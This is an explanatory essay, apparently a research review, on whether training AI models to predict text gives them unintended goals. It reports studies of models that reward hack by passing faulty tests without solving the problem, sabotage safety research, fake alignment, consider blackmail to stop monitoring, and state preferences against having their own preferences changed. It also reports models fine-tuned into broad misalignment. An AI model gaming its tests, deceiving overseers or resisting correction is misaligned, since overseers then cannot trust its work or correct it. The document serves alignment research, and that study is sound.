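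When a model is trained on an archive, none of the records depend on the model's output. Training therefore never rewards the model for influencing events, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that it never penalises the model for taking its influence into account either. The archive also contains examples of people reasoning about how others will react to their forecasts, and a capable model might learn to reason the same way about its own forecasts.

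In their example, people ask such a model for the price of a share a year from now and trade on the answer. If the model predicts a fall, people sell and the price falls. Even those who wanted the price to rise do better individually by selling. If the model chose whichever answer would prove most accurate, it would favour highly predictable worlds, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that dead humans are easier to predict than live ones.

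That last step requires the model to choose its answers by how accurate they will turn out to be, and Hubinger and colleagues say they don't assume that models generally do this. The model would also have to recognise itself as the forecaster in its picture of the world. Some alignment researchers expect training to produce this recognition, because a network that modelled its own behaviour separately from the machinery producing it would store the same information twice. Others reply that a network has to learn about itself from data, as it does about anything else, and note that a file-compression program isn't especially good at compressing its own source code.

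Stuart Armstrong's proposal, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive without relying on what the model recognises. Before each question, a random device determines whether anyone will read the answer. If nobody will, the answer stays sealed, and the developers later score it against what happened. If people will read it, the developers don't score it. The score therefore depends only on events that the answer couldn't have affected.

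The oracle in effect predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. If the first bank has an 8 per cent chance of a run without a forecast, the oracle should answer 0.08. When the newspaper prints this, the chance falls to 6.4 per cent, so the published forecast is slightly too high. The method is also slow. If the device seals one answer in 100, the developers have to ask 100 questions on average for each score.

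Hubinger and colleagues consider a related idea, prompting a language model as if the random device had chosen "no", but they are fairly pessimistic about it. The model might predict that somebody had tampered with the device. Other AI systems might predict the model's sealed answer and act on their prediction, so the answer would still affect the world. They are more hopeful about having the model predict a world without powerful AI. Asking only about the past would also prevent the answer from directly influencing what it predicts, provided the model correctly infers that the period is over.

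### Hypotheses with agents inside them

The influence could also go the other way, with the things a predictor considers changing its predictions. Paul Christiano described an extreme case in 2016. He started from the universal prior, part of the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's theoretical ideal of prediction. This prior treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

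Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make an easily located part of their own universe reproduce that person's data exactly, until the person asked a question whose answer they wanted to influence. Up to that point, their program would fit the data as well as the correct explanation. The universal prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so their program would have 1,024 times the weight of the correct one if it were 10 bits shorter, and about a thousandth of the weight if it were 10 bits longer.

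Christiano argued that the manipulators' program might well be shorter than an honest one. An honest program has to specify where in our universe the data come from, which takes many bits. The manipulators can work that out for themselves by looking for people who make important decisions.

The argument is hard to apply to real systems. No computer can calculate the universal prior, and its weights depend on which programming language one uses to measure a program's length. A neural network doesn't simulate universes to predict a sentence, and a theory about manipulators would use computation without improving the network's predictions of the training text.

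A sufficiently capable predictor might still reason about such beings in outline. In a comment on *formal inner alignment prospectus*, a character called Dr Nefarious wants to manipulate anyone who predicts him. If somebody asks a model what he will do, the model can answer correctly only by giving an answer he controls. Users can avoid asking about Dr Nefarious, but the worry about the universal prior is that he could affect the answers to other questions too. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which a predictor concludes that its training data came from a simulation run by a future AI, which may change the simulation at any moment.

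The malign prior matters most for designs meant to approach ideal reasoning, such as Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues rely on extra computing power in their fallback argument, but if Scientist AI's prior resembled Solomonoff's, that extra power might bring its predictions closer to the manipulators' answers.

### Predicting what another AI would write

A more practical hazard arises if people ask a predictor to continue a document that claims to contain something no human has yet written. The document might claim to give a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI, for example. The predictor then has to infer who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to seeing the record of an exceptionally strong chess game. If the game was played in 1990, the players were probably brilliant humans, but if it was played in 2022, at least one was almost certainly a computer.

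Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 to humans writing the solution within a year. It gives 1 in 10,000 to the existence of a hidden, hostile superintelligence that would certainly publish a fake one to manipulate readers. Once somebody tells it that the document exists, the probability that the superintelligence wrote it is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.00001) = 0.91

The predictor should then write what it expects a hostile superintelligence to write. If humans had a 1 in 100 chance of finding the solution, the same calculation would give about 1 per cent. More ambitious requests are therefore more dangerous, even if the predictor's beliefs are reasonable.

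This matters even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues note that it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying to act as a hostile superintelligence would. They also report that when GPT-3.5 continued an essay on the future of AI, it ended by attributing the essay to "an AI writer". The example is weak evidence about base models because GPT-3.5 had been through post-training, but it shows a model treating an AI as the likely author of its text.

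Hubinger and colleagues discuss several remedies, none of which they consider complete:

- Users could describe a world where advanced AI is unlikely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But a superintelligence that already existed could fake the evidence of the disaster, so the probability of its existence sets a limit on how unlikely a request can safely be.
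- Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict such text. An AI in the predicted world might still persuade people to write what it wanted.
- Users could split a hard problem into many modest requests. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a hostile AI's answer, 100 requests would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one.
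- Users could ask only for work that humans might plausibly produce. This is the most dependable remedy, but it gives up the superhuman results that made the predictor attractive.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* nevertheless describes careful prompting of predictive models as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from AI. The danger it describes would come from an agent the network imitates, so the network wouldn't need any drives of its own.

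### Which training arrangements open the routes

Whether training can reward influence depends on what happens between a prediction and the score.

| Arrangement | Can training reward influence on the world? |
|---|---|
| Fitting to a fixed archive | No |
| Refitting to data that earlier forecasts affected | Not directly, but forecasts can drift towards self-fulfilling values |
| Keeping the version that was most accurate after release | Yes |
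| Reinforcement learning on the results of published forecasts | Yes |
| Scoring only sealed answers, as in the counterfactual oracle | No, unless something else reveals or predicts them |

An ordinary base model is in the first row, so predictive loss can't lead it to influence by the most direct route during training. Splintering is still possible because, according to *Partial Agency*, a learned optimiser could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term goals.

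The last two hazards don't depend on feedback from the world, so training on a fixed archive doesn't protect against them. A base model that has never influenced anything could still write what it predicts a hostile AI would write, because that might be the most accurate continuation of the prompt. People have to guard against these hazards through their choice of training text and what they ask the model to predict.

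## Training experiments on proxy goals

Experiments can partly answer whether training an AI to predict a fixed archive gives it unintended drives. Researchers can train a network on a known objective, change its circumstances and watch what it does. If it keeps doing something unwanted, it may have a lasting goal, which step 1 of the pessimistic argument requires. In that case, it will look for another way to get the same result when the usual one fails. It may instead have a habit, which a situation triggers regardless of the result. A language model may also be continuing the text as a character from its training data would, in which case it will stop when the text calls for a different character.

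Most of the experiments used reinforcement learning, so they apply only indirectly to a network that learned from predictive loss.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

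The agent still avoided the hazards, so it hadn't lost its skills. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, when a system stays capable in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The reward was correct on every training level, but getting the coin and going right earned the same points there, much as sweetness and energy went together for ancestral humans. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

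*CoinRun* (2023) describes a separate attempt, in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels reached the randomly placed coin 59.13 per cent of the time, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the small advantage may have come only from being better at staying alive.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, but this one went through it all 114 times it reached it. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future points, gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, so the agent was moving away from the positions with the highest estimates. This looks more like a skilful habit of moving right than a plan to reach a valued place, and Langosco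 and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate a learned optimiser.

Another of their games is a closer analogy to a taste for sugar. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test reversed that ratio, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. Those pictures are reasonably comparable to sucralose, since they resembled what the agent had learned to collect but were useless to it.

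It is also hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was always a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had followed colour rather than shape, although the training reward had favoured neither.

### A proxy without reinforcement learning

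In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found similar failures in other systems. Their definition requires only that a system's behaviour fit some unintended goal. The system doesn't have to represent that goal or want to pursue it, so a habit can count.

In one of their games, an agent earns points for apples, loses points when monsters hit it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games didn't do this, and they had encountered situations without monsters during training.

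In another experiment, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, even though the agent had access to its running score. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This was an ordinary failure of skill, and the agent lost fewer points that way than by competently following the wrong partner.

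One example used no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter base model, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues in which a person asks the computer to evaluate a sum with two unknown values, such as j + o − 6. The computer asks for each value and then answers. Gopher did well on new sums with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

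Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering. But every sample dialogue in the prompt had a question before the answer, so another question was also a reasonable prediction of how the pattern would continue. Nothing in the example suggests that Gopher would try to bring about questions anywhere else. The behavior came from the prompt, and a different prompt would remove it.

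### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a fairly small set of 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AIs should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

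According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or after fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it mattered what the answers implied about whoever was giving them.

The fine-tuning used only predictive loss, with no reward, to raise the probability of the tokens in the flawed answers. The experiment therefore bears directly on step 4, the claim that the pessimistic argument still holds when the loss is purely predictive. It shows that lowering this loss on a narrow set of texts can change a model's behaviour on very different ones. But GPT-4o had already been trained to be a helpful assistant, and part of the effect may come from undoing that training.

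The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues' best-known figure, about 20 per cent misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that they picked after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was about 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen beforehand.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and had both complete 240 sentences. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model's secure-code copy wrote that it would end the friendship, while its insecure-code copy described hunting the person down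 with a gun.

They repeated the training with two random seeds, the starting values for a training program's random choices. Only 2 of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so once. In the affected models the misalignment usually appeared late, so stopping training early would have avoided most of the harm. By the last version saved before it appeared, these models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task.

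*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect more widely, with alignment falling in all four model families it examined. Its two open models had 235 billion and 397 billion parameters, so the result agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that large models are more susceptible.

Two of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein found to be affected only once were base models. This table gives the drop in alignment score for insecure code compared with secure code:

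| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, post-trained | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The base models were originally trained and then fine-tuned with predictive loss, so their four runs are unusually relevant to step 4. These runs suggest that broad misalignment can appear without any reinforcement learning, but less reliably and in a milder form than in the post-trained DeepSeek model. Two seeds per model are too few to conclude much more. Base models' training text may also include writing by post-trained AIs, which would make the comparison less clear.

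Schreiber and Goldstein found that, across all their models, higher starting scores tended to fall further. This fits the idea that fine-tuning wears away good behaviour from earlier training, though they caution that models with higher starting scores may just be more sensitive to any kind of fine-tuning.

### Characters learned from text

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also made it broadly misaligned, so the effect isn't limited to code. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible as the ordinary one, so the erosion of safety training can't fully explain the effect.

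They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many simpler patterns, to find which patterns had become stronger after fine-tuning. They named the most influential one the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed their misalignment.

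On this account, the original training on text gave the network a stock of characters. Fine-tuning on flawed answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, because that lowers the loss, and the rest of their personality comes along. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the writer of the answers is malicious, that a malicious writer supplies insecure code 90 per cent of the time, and that an ordinary writer does so 5 per cent of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability that the writer is malicious is

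0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15

After two such answers the probability is 0.77, and after three it is 0.98. But if the user has asked for insecure code to use in a class, both kinds of writer would supply it, so the probability stays at 0.01. This would explain why the teaching examples did no harm. Fine-tuning adjusts parameters and doesn't carry out this calculation, but it could have much the same effect by strengthening whichever character best fits the examples.

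Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of the characters. They found similar patterns in four open models and searched a million web documents for text connected with them. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening individual patterns in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

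This is fairly good evidence that the model copied a character from its training text, and it makes the result look less like splintering. The tendencies that appeared were recognisable from fiction, rather than alien ones that happened to correlate with low loss. They were still unwanted, and nobody had trained the model to have them. A model that played a villain for long enough could also do as much damage as one with a harmful drive.

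It is less clear how long the misalignment lasts. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that such repairs can be incomplete. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, a GPT-4o model misaligned in the same way showed almost no misalignment in standard tests. When the prompt resembled the original coding examples, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight test questions.

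A model with a lasting goal might also behave well in tests to hide that goal, but it would have no obvious reason to stop hiding it just because a prompt mentioned code. A character or habit tied to that kind of text explains the result more simply.

The explanation isn't settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) observes that the rival accounts rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has been able to test them properly against each other. It also objects to treating misalignment as one quantity, because models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations. The character account can explain this difference, since different examples would call up different characters, but it would be more convincing if its proponents had predicted which ones.

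### Learning to cheat

Reinforcement learning on a faulty reward can also lead to broad misalignment. In reward hacking, a system exploits a flaw in the scoring to score highly without doing the intended task. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on real coding tasks from the company's own training, where a program could pass the automatic checks without solving the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also began to cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and pretend to be better aligned than they were.

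The most informative result came from changing the training instructions to present cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests and gave the model hints about how to get past the tests. They then measured misalignment in several ways, including one scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it, and another where it could frame a colleague to gain a larger role. Across five training runs, the models that had learned to cheat had average misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models told that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

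Both groups ended up cheating, and the reward was the same, but one sentence of context made a large difference. This suggests that rewarding cheating is not enough to build a general drive to deceive or gain power. A more plausible explanation is that the model had learned from text that people who cheat without permission tend to be untrustworthy in other ways.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change that association in advance, using predictive loss. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat it was more misaligned than before, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. They also trained models on documents that linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences. As intended, these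 models gave more consequentialist answers after they learned to cheat.

Training on text can therefore influence what a model learns from later reinforcement learning. The effect seems more predictable when the text creates a new association than when it has to override an old one. Jose and Stastny suspect that the original training on text had linked cheating to bad character too firmly for their documents to undo. Their experiment also suggests that a model's stated opinions may not be a reliable guide to its tendencies.

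Other attempts have found less misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute with other models. A reader of the post remarked that misalignment was low on every test except the one about framing a colleague, and that the error bars were fairly wide. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in this replication. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight, but scored zero on their main test of broad misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports cheating without severe misalignment. It seems that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour, but often doesn't.

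The cheating itself may be better evidence for a proxy goal. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and scored the programs with an incomplete set of tests that had three known weaknesses. The pass rate on these tests rose to 86 per cent. On a complete set, it reached 49 per cent and then fell to 12 per cent as cheating became prevalent. Late in training, one model wrote in its reasoning that its program did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

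When Beigi and colleagues fixed some of the weaknesses in the tests, the models switched to exploiting those that still earned a reward. When they scored the models with the complete tests instead, open cheating declined, but it quickly returned when they restored the faulty tests. The models behaved as if they were trying to get the tests to accept their programs by whatever means worked, since a habit of using one trick wouldn't change so readily. Some of this flexibility may come from further training, though, because in some experiments Beigi and colleagues changed the reward while the models were still learning.

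Even if this is a real goal, it is close to what the training rewarded, and the model can satisfy it within a single task. It also came from training that scored the results of the model's actions, which predictive training on recorded text never does.

### What prediction alone builds

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that were trained only to predict. They generated the training sequences themselves, so they knew exactly what a perfect predictor should believe at each point.

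One of their example processes produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who has seen nothing yet should give the next digit a 50 per cent chance of being 0. So should someone who has just seen "01", because the random digit comes next, but only this second person knows that a 0 must follow the random digit. A belief state is a full set of probabilities for where the process currently is. Two belief states can give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones.

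The belief state after each new token follows from the one before:

new belief in a state = probability of reaching that state and producing the token / total probability of the token

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two more complicated processes and looked for these probabilities in the networks' internal activity. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's activity reproduced the fractal, which became clearer as training progressed. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input, so it wasn't an artefact of the method.

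The second process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. If the network kept only that forecast, it would lose the differences between those states. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the belief states were inside the network. Differences between the true belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these distances, while differences between next-token forecasts accounted for 31 per cent. The network had therefore kept information that did not help predict the next token but could help predict later ones.

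This is strong evidence that training a network to predict data can give it a model of whatever produces the data. It isn't evidence that the network has a goal, because a network can track a process's state without favouring any state. Shai and colleagues didn't test for goals. Their networks were also tiny compared with language models, and were trained on processes with only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They showed that the beliefs were present but didn't establish how the networks compute them.

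Their framework also suggests that, to predict text from many different writers well, a base model would have to infer from the context what sort of writer produced the text and what state that writer is in. That estimate would include the writer's aims, which fits the character explanation of emergent misalignment well. A lasting goal of the model's own would instead stay the same whoever was writing.

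### Telling a goal from a habit or a character

Experiments that look for such a persistent aim in base models are hard to find, but researchers have measured goal-directed behaviour in language models that act as agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moves around a grid towards a target. The agent performed just as well when the layout changed without making the task harder, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also searched its internal activity for information about its distance from the target and its planned moves. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models kept roughly the same ranking across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model.

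In tests like these, the researchers supply the goal. If a base model did well, that would show that it can play an agent with that goal, which both sides already accept. To test step 1, researchers have to look for a goal that nobody supplied, and change the circumstances in ways that distinguish between the possible explanations.

| Change | If it has a lasting goal | If it has a habit | If it is playing a character |
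|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual way to the result | It tries another way | It repeats the old response | It tries another way if the character would |
| Replace the speaker with someone who wants the opposite | The tendency remains | The tendency remains if the trigger does | The tendency reverses |
| Train a new model without stories about such characters | The tendency may remain | The tendency may remain | The tendency weakens |

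The permeable wall in CoinRun was a test of the first kind, and so was closing the weaknesses in Beigi and colleagues' tests. Vetter and colleagues took a step towards the third kind by searching web documents and tracing the characters to existing text, but they didn't retrain a model without that text.

Researchers could test a base model on stories kept out of its training data. Suppose a machine stays on in 30 per cent of the stories where somebody considers switching it off. A model that gives this ending a probability of 30 per cent has no tendency to explain. A model that gives it 40 per cent, whether the speaker is the machine, its owner or its enemy, may have a drive, or may just predict such stories poorly. The researchers could then rewrite the stories so that different words and actions keep the machine on. If the model still gave that outcome extra probability after all these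 changes, a lasting goal would become more plausible, but if the extra probability depended on particular words, the model would have a habit. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether training on prediction produces the tendency regularly or only by accident.

A drive that survived training would be hard to detect because it would probably appear only in unfamiliar circumstances, where researchers have no human text to compare with the model's probabilities. They would have to put the base model in such circumstances, for example by connecting its outputs to a simulated world for thousands of steps, and check whether the same results recurred as it played many different characters. A negative result would not show what a more capable model would do.

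## What released models show

Researchers can also study finished models without training anything. They can ask a model what it prefers, check whether it repeats its mistakes, or read records of what it did. The results mostly concern step 2 of the pessimistic argument, the claim that greater capability makes preferences coherent. Almost all of them come from models that have been through post-training, so they are limited evidence about a pure predictor.

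### Asking models to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choices of 23 models fit a single scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the models two events at a time, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the two outcomes.

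The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program chose the pairs whose ranking was still unclear. The researchers then gave every outcome a utility in the form of a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which equals 0.5 at 0 and 0.84 at 1. If x has a mean of 2, y has a mean of 1, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84 per cent of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers kept out of the fitting, the model is behaving as though it ranked outcomes on one scale.

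The predictions improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences, like those in the money pump, fell below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in 25 per cent of triples, because 2 of the 8 possible patterns of choice are circular. More capable models also came closer to the expected utility formula. For instance, their utility for a 50 per cent chance of $100 was closer to halfway between their utilities for $100 and for nothing.

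Step 2 predicts this trend, but some of it may only reflect better understanding. A weak model may not understand what a national carbon tax is, and its answers about one will then be close to random. A stronger model has been trained on many human opinions about taxes, money and asteroids, and those opinions are fairly consistent on most of these pairs. It could produce a consistent ranking by predicting what a sensible person would answer.

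The models' answers to open questions matched their rankings less well. Mazeika and colleagues asked, for example, which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire, and compared the answers with the model's fitted utilities. The largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60 per cent of the time.

### Wording, order and the speaker

One criticism of such studies is that a model's answers shift with the wording of the question and the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues found that order does matter in close comparisons, where GPT-4o often chose "A" whichever outcome it labelled and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They interpret this as indifference between the outcomes, since the prompt forces a choice. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and it improved the fit of the utilities across many models.

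The better fit shows that one can separate the habit from the ranking. It is weaker evidence that the habit reflects indifference, since removing any bias towards a letter would improve the fit. A model acting in the world also can't use the averaging, because it gets its options in one order and acts on one answer.

Wording seems to matter less. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long programming tasks. The resulting utilities correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the answers aren't noise, though it covers only two models from one company. The correlation can also stay high even if many closely ranked pairs switch order, because the outcomes range from a gift of $10 to an asteroid strike.

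The rankings changed a great deal with the role the model was given. To compare models with politicians, the researchers told a model that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce conflicting rankings. Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models for their main experiments, so the ranking that appears when the prompt names nobody probably belongs to the assistant character that post-training created, and the network may not keep it in every role.

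Some of the preferences were certainly not ones that a developer would choose. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers derived these rates by fitting a curve to the model's utility for N units of each good:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

If two goods have the same a, and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), so a small gap can produce a large rate. With a hypothetical a of 0.2, a gap of 0.46 gives a rate of about ten to one, and that gap is small compared with the range of the fitted utilities, which ran from roughly −3 to 3. The bias may be real, but "ten lives for one" suggests a settled policy, when the rate may come from a slight tilt in many separate answers.

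Other results were mixed. Larger models generally ranked outcomes lower if they involved gaining power by force. They also ranked outcomes lower if their own preferences would change, especially as the preferences got stronger. Omohundro's argument about goal protection would lead us to expect this. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. A model loses nothing by stating a preference in a questionnaire, so its answer is poor evidence of what it would do to satisfy that preference.

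The models' utilities also became more alike as capability rose, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training text overlaps. If they are right, predictive training shapes what models say they prefer, but it would push them towards something in the shared text rather than give each network its own accidental set of drives. Similar post-training at different companies could also make the models' utilities more alike, and a study of chat models can't separate the two causes.

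### The hot mess

Sohl-Dickstein reached the opposite conclusion about intelligence and coherence in his 2023 essay. He thought that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a severe constraint that gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. He tested this with a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, without knowing what he hoped to find. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

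The survey measured people's impressions, and they may rank an ant as more coherent than a politician because they see far more of the politician's conflicting projects. Jakub raised a different objection in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence. Humans, for example, are thoroughly inconsistent and have driven many species to extinction.

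Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the impressions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

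incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers four times.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 1 |

A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first row. The researchers mostly used a version of this calculation for probabilities over multiple-choice answers. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

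The models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median were clearly more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. But giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, so length by itself is probably not the cause. A model that loses track of the problem may both reason for longer and reach an arbitrary answer.

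In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the answers vary less. Suppose a larger model cuts bias² from 40 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10. Its answers are now more accurate and more consistent, but its incoherence has risen from 33 to 50 per cent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this criticism with an extreme example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which makes hardly any errors but whose error is nearly all variance. By the same definition, a system that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent.

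*The Hot Mess of AI* uses the word "incoherence" in its abstract in the listing for ICLR, a machine learning conference, but the later text uses "error-incoherence". The later term is better because the ratio describes a model's mistakes, not its aims. For example, a chess player who always wants to win may still blunder in a different way each time.

### A predictor that imitates an optimiser

In one of their experiments, Hägele and colleagues used networks trained only to predict. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl by taking small steps downhill, and recorded 20,000 of its runs as strings of digits. They then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next digit. After training, they had each network generate its own path down the bowl, adding each predicted step to the current position before the network predicted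 the next one.

Larger networks predicted better and finished closer to the bottom. Their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so most of the remaining error was variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to stick to it over many steps.

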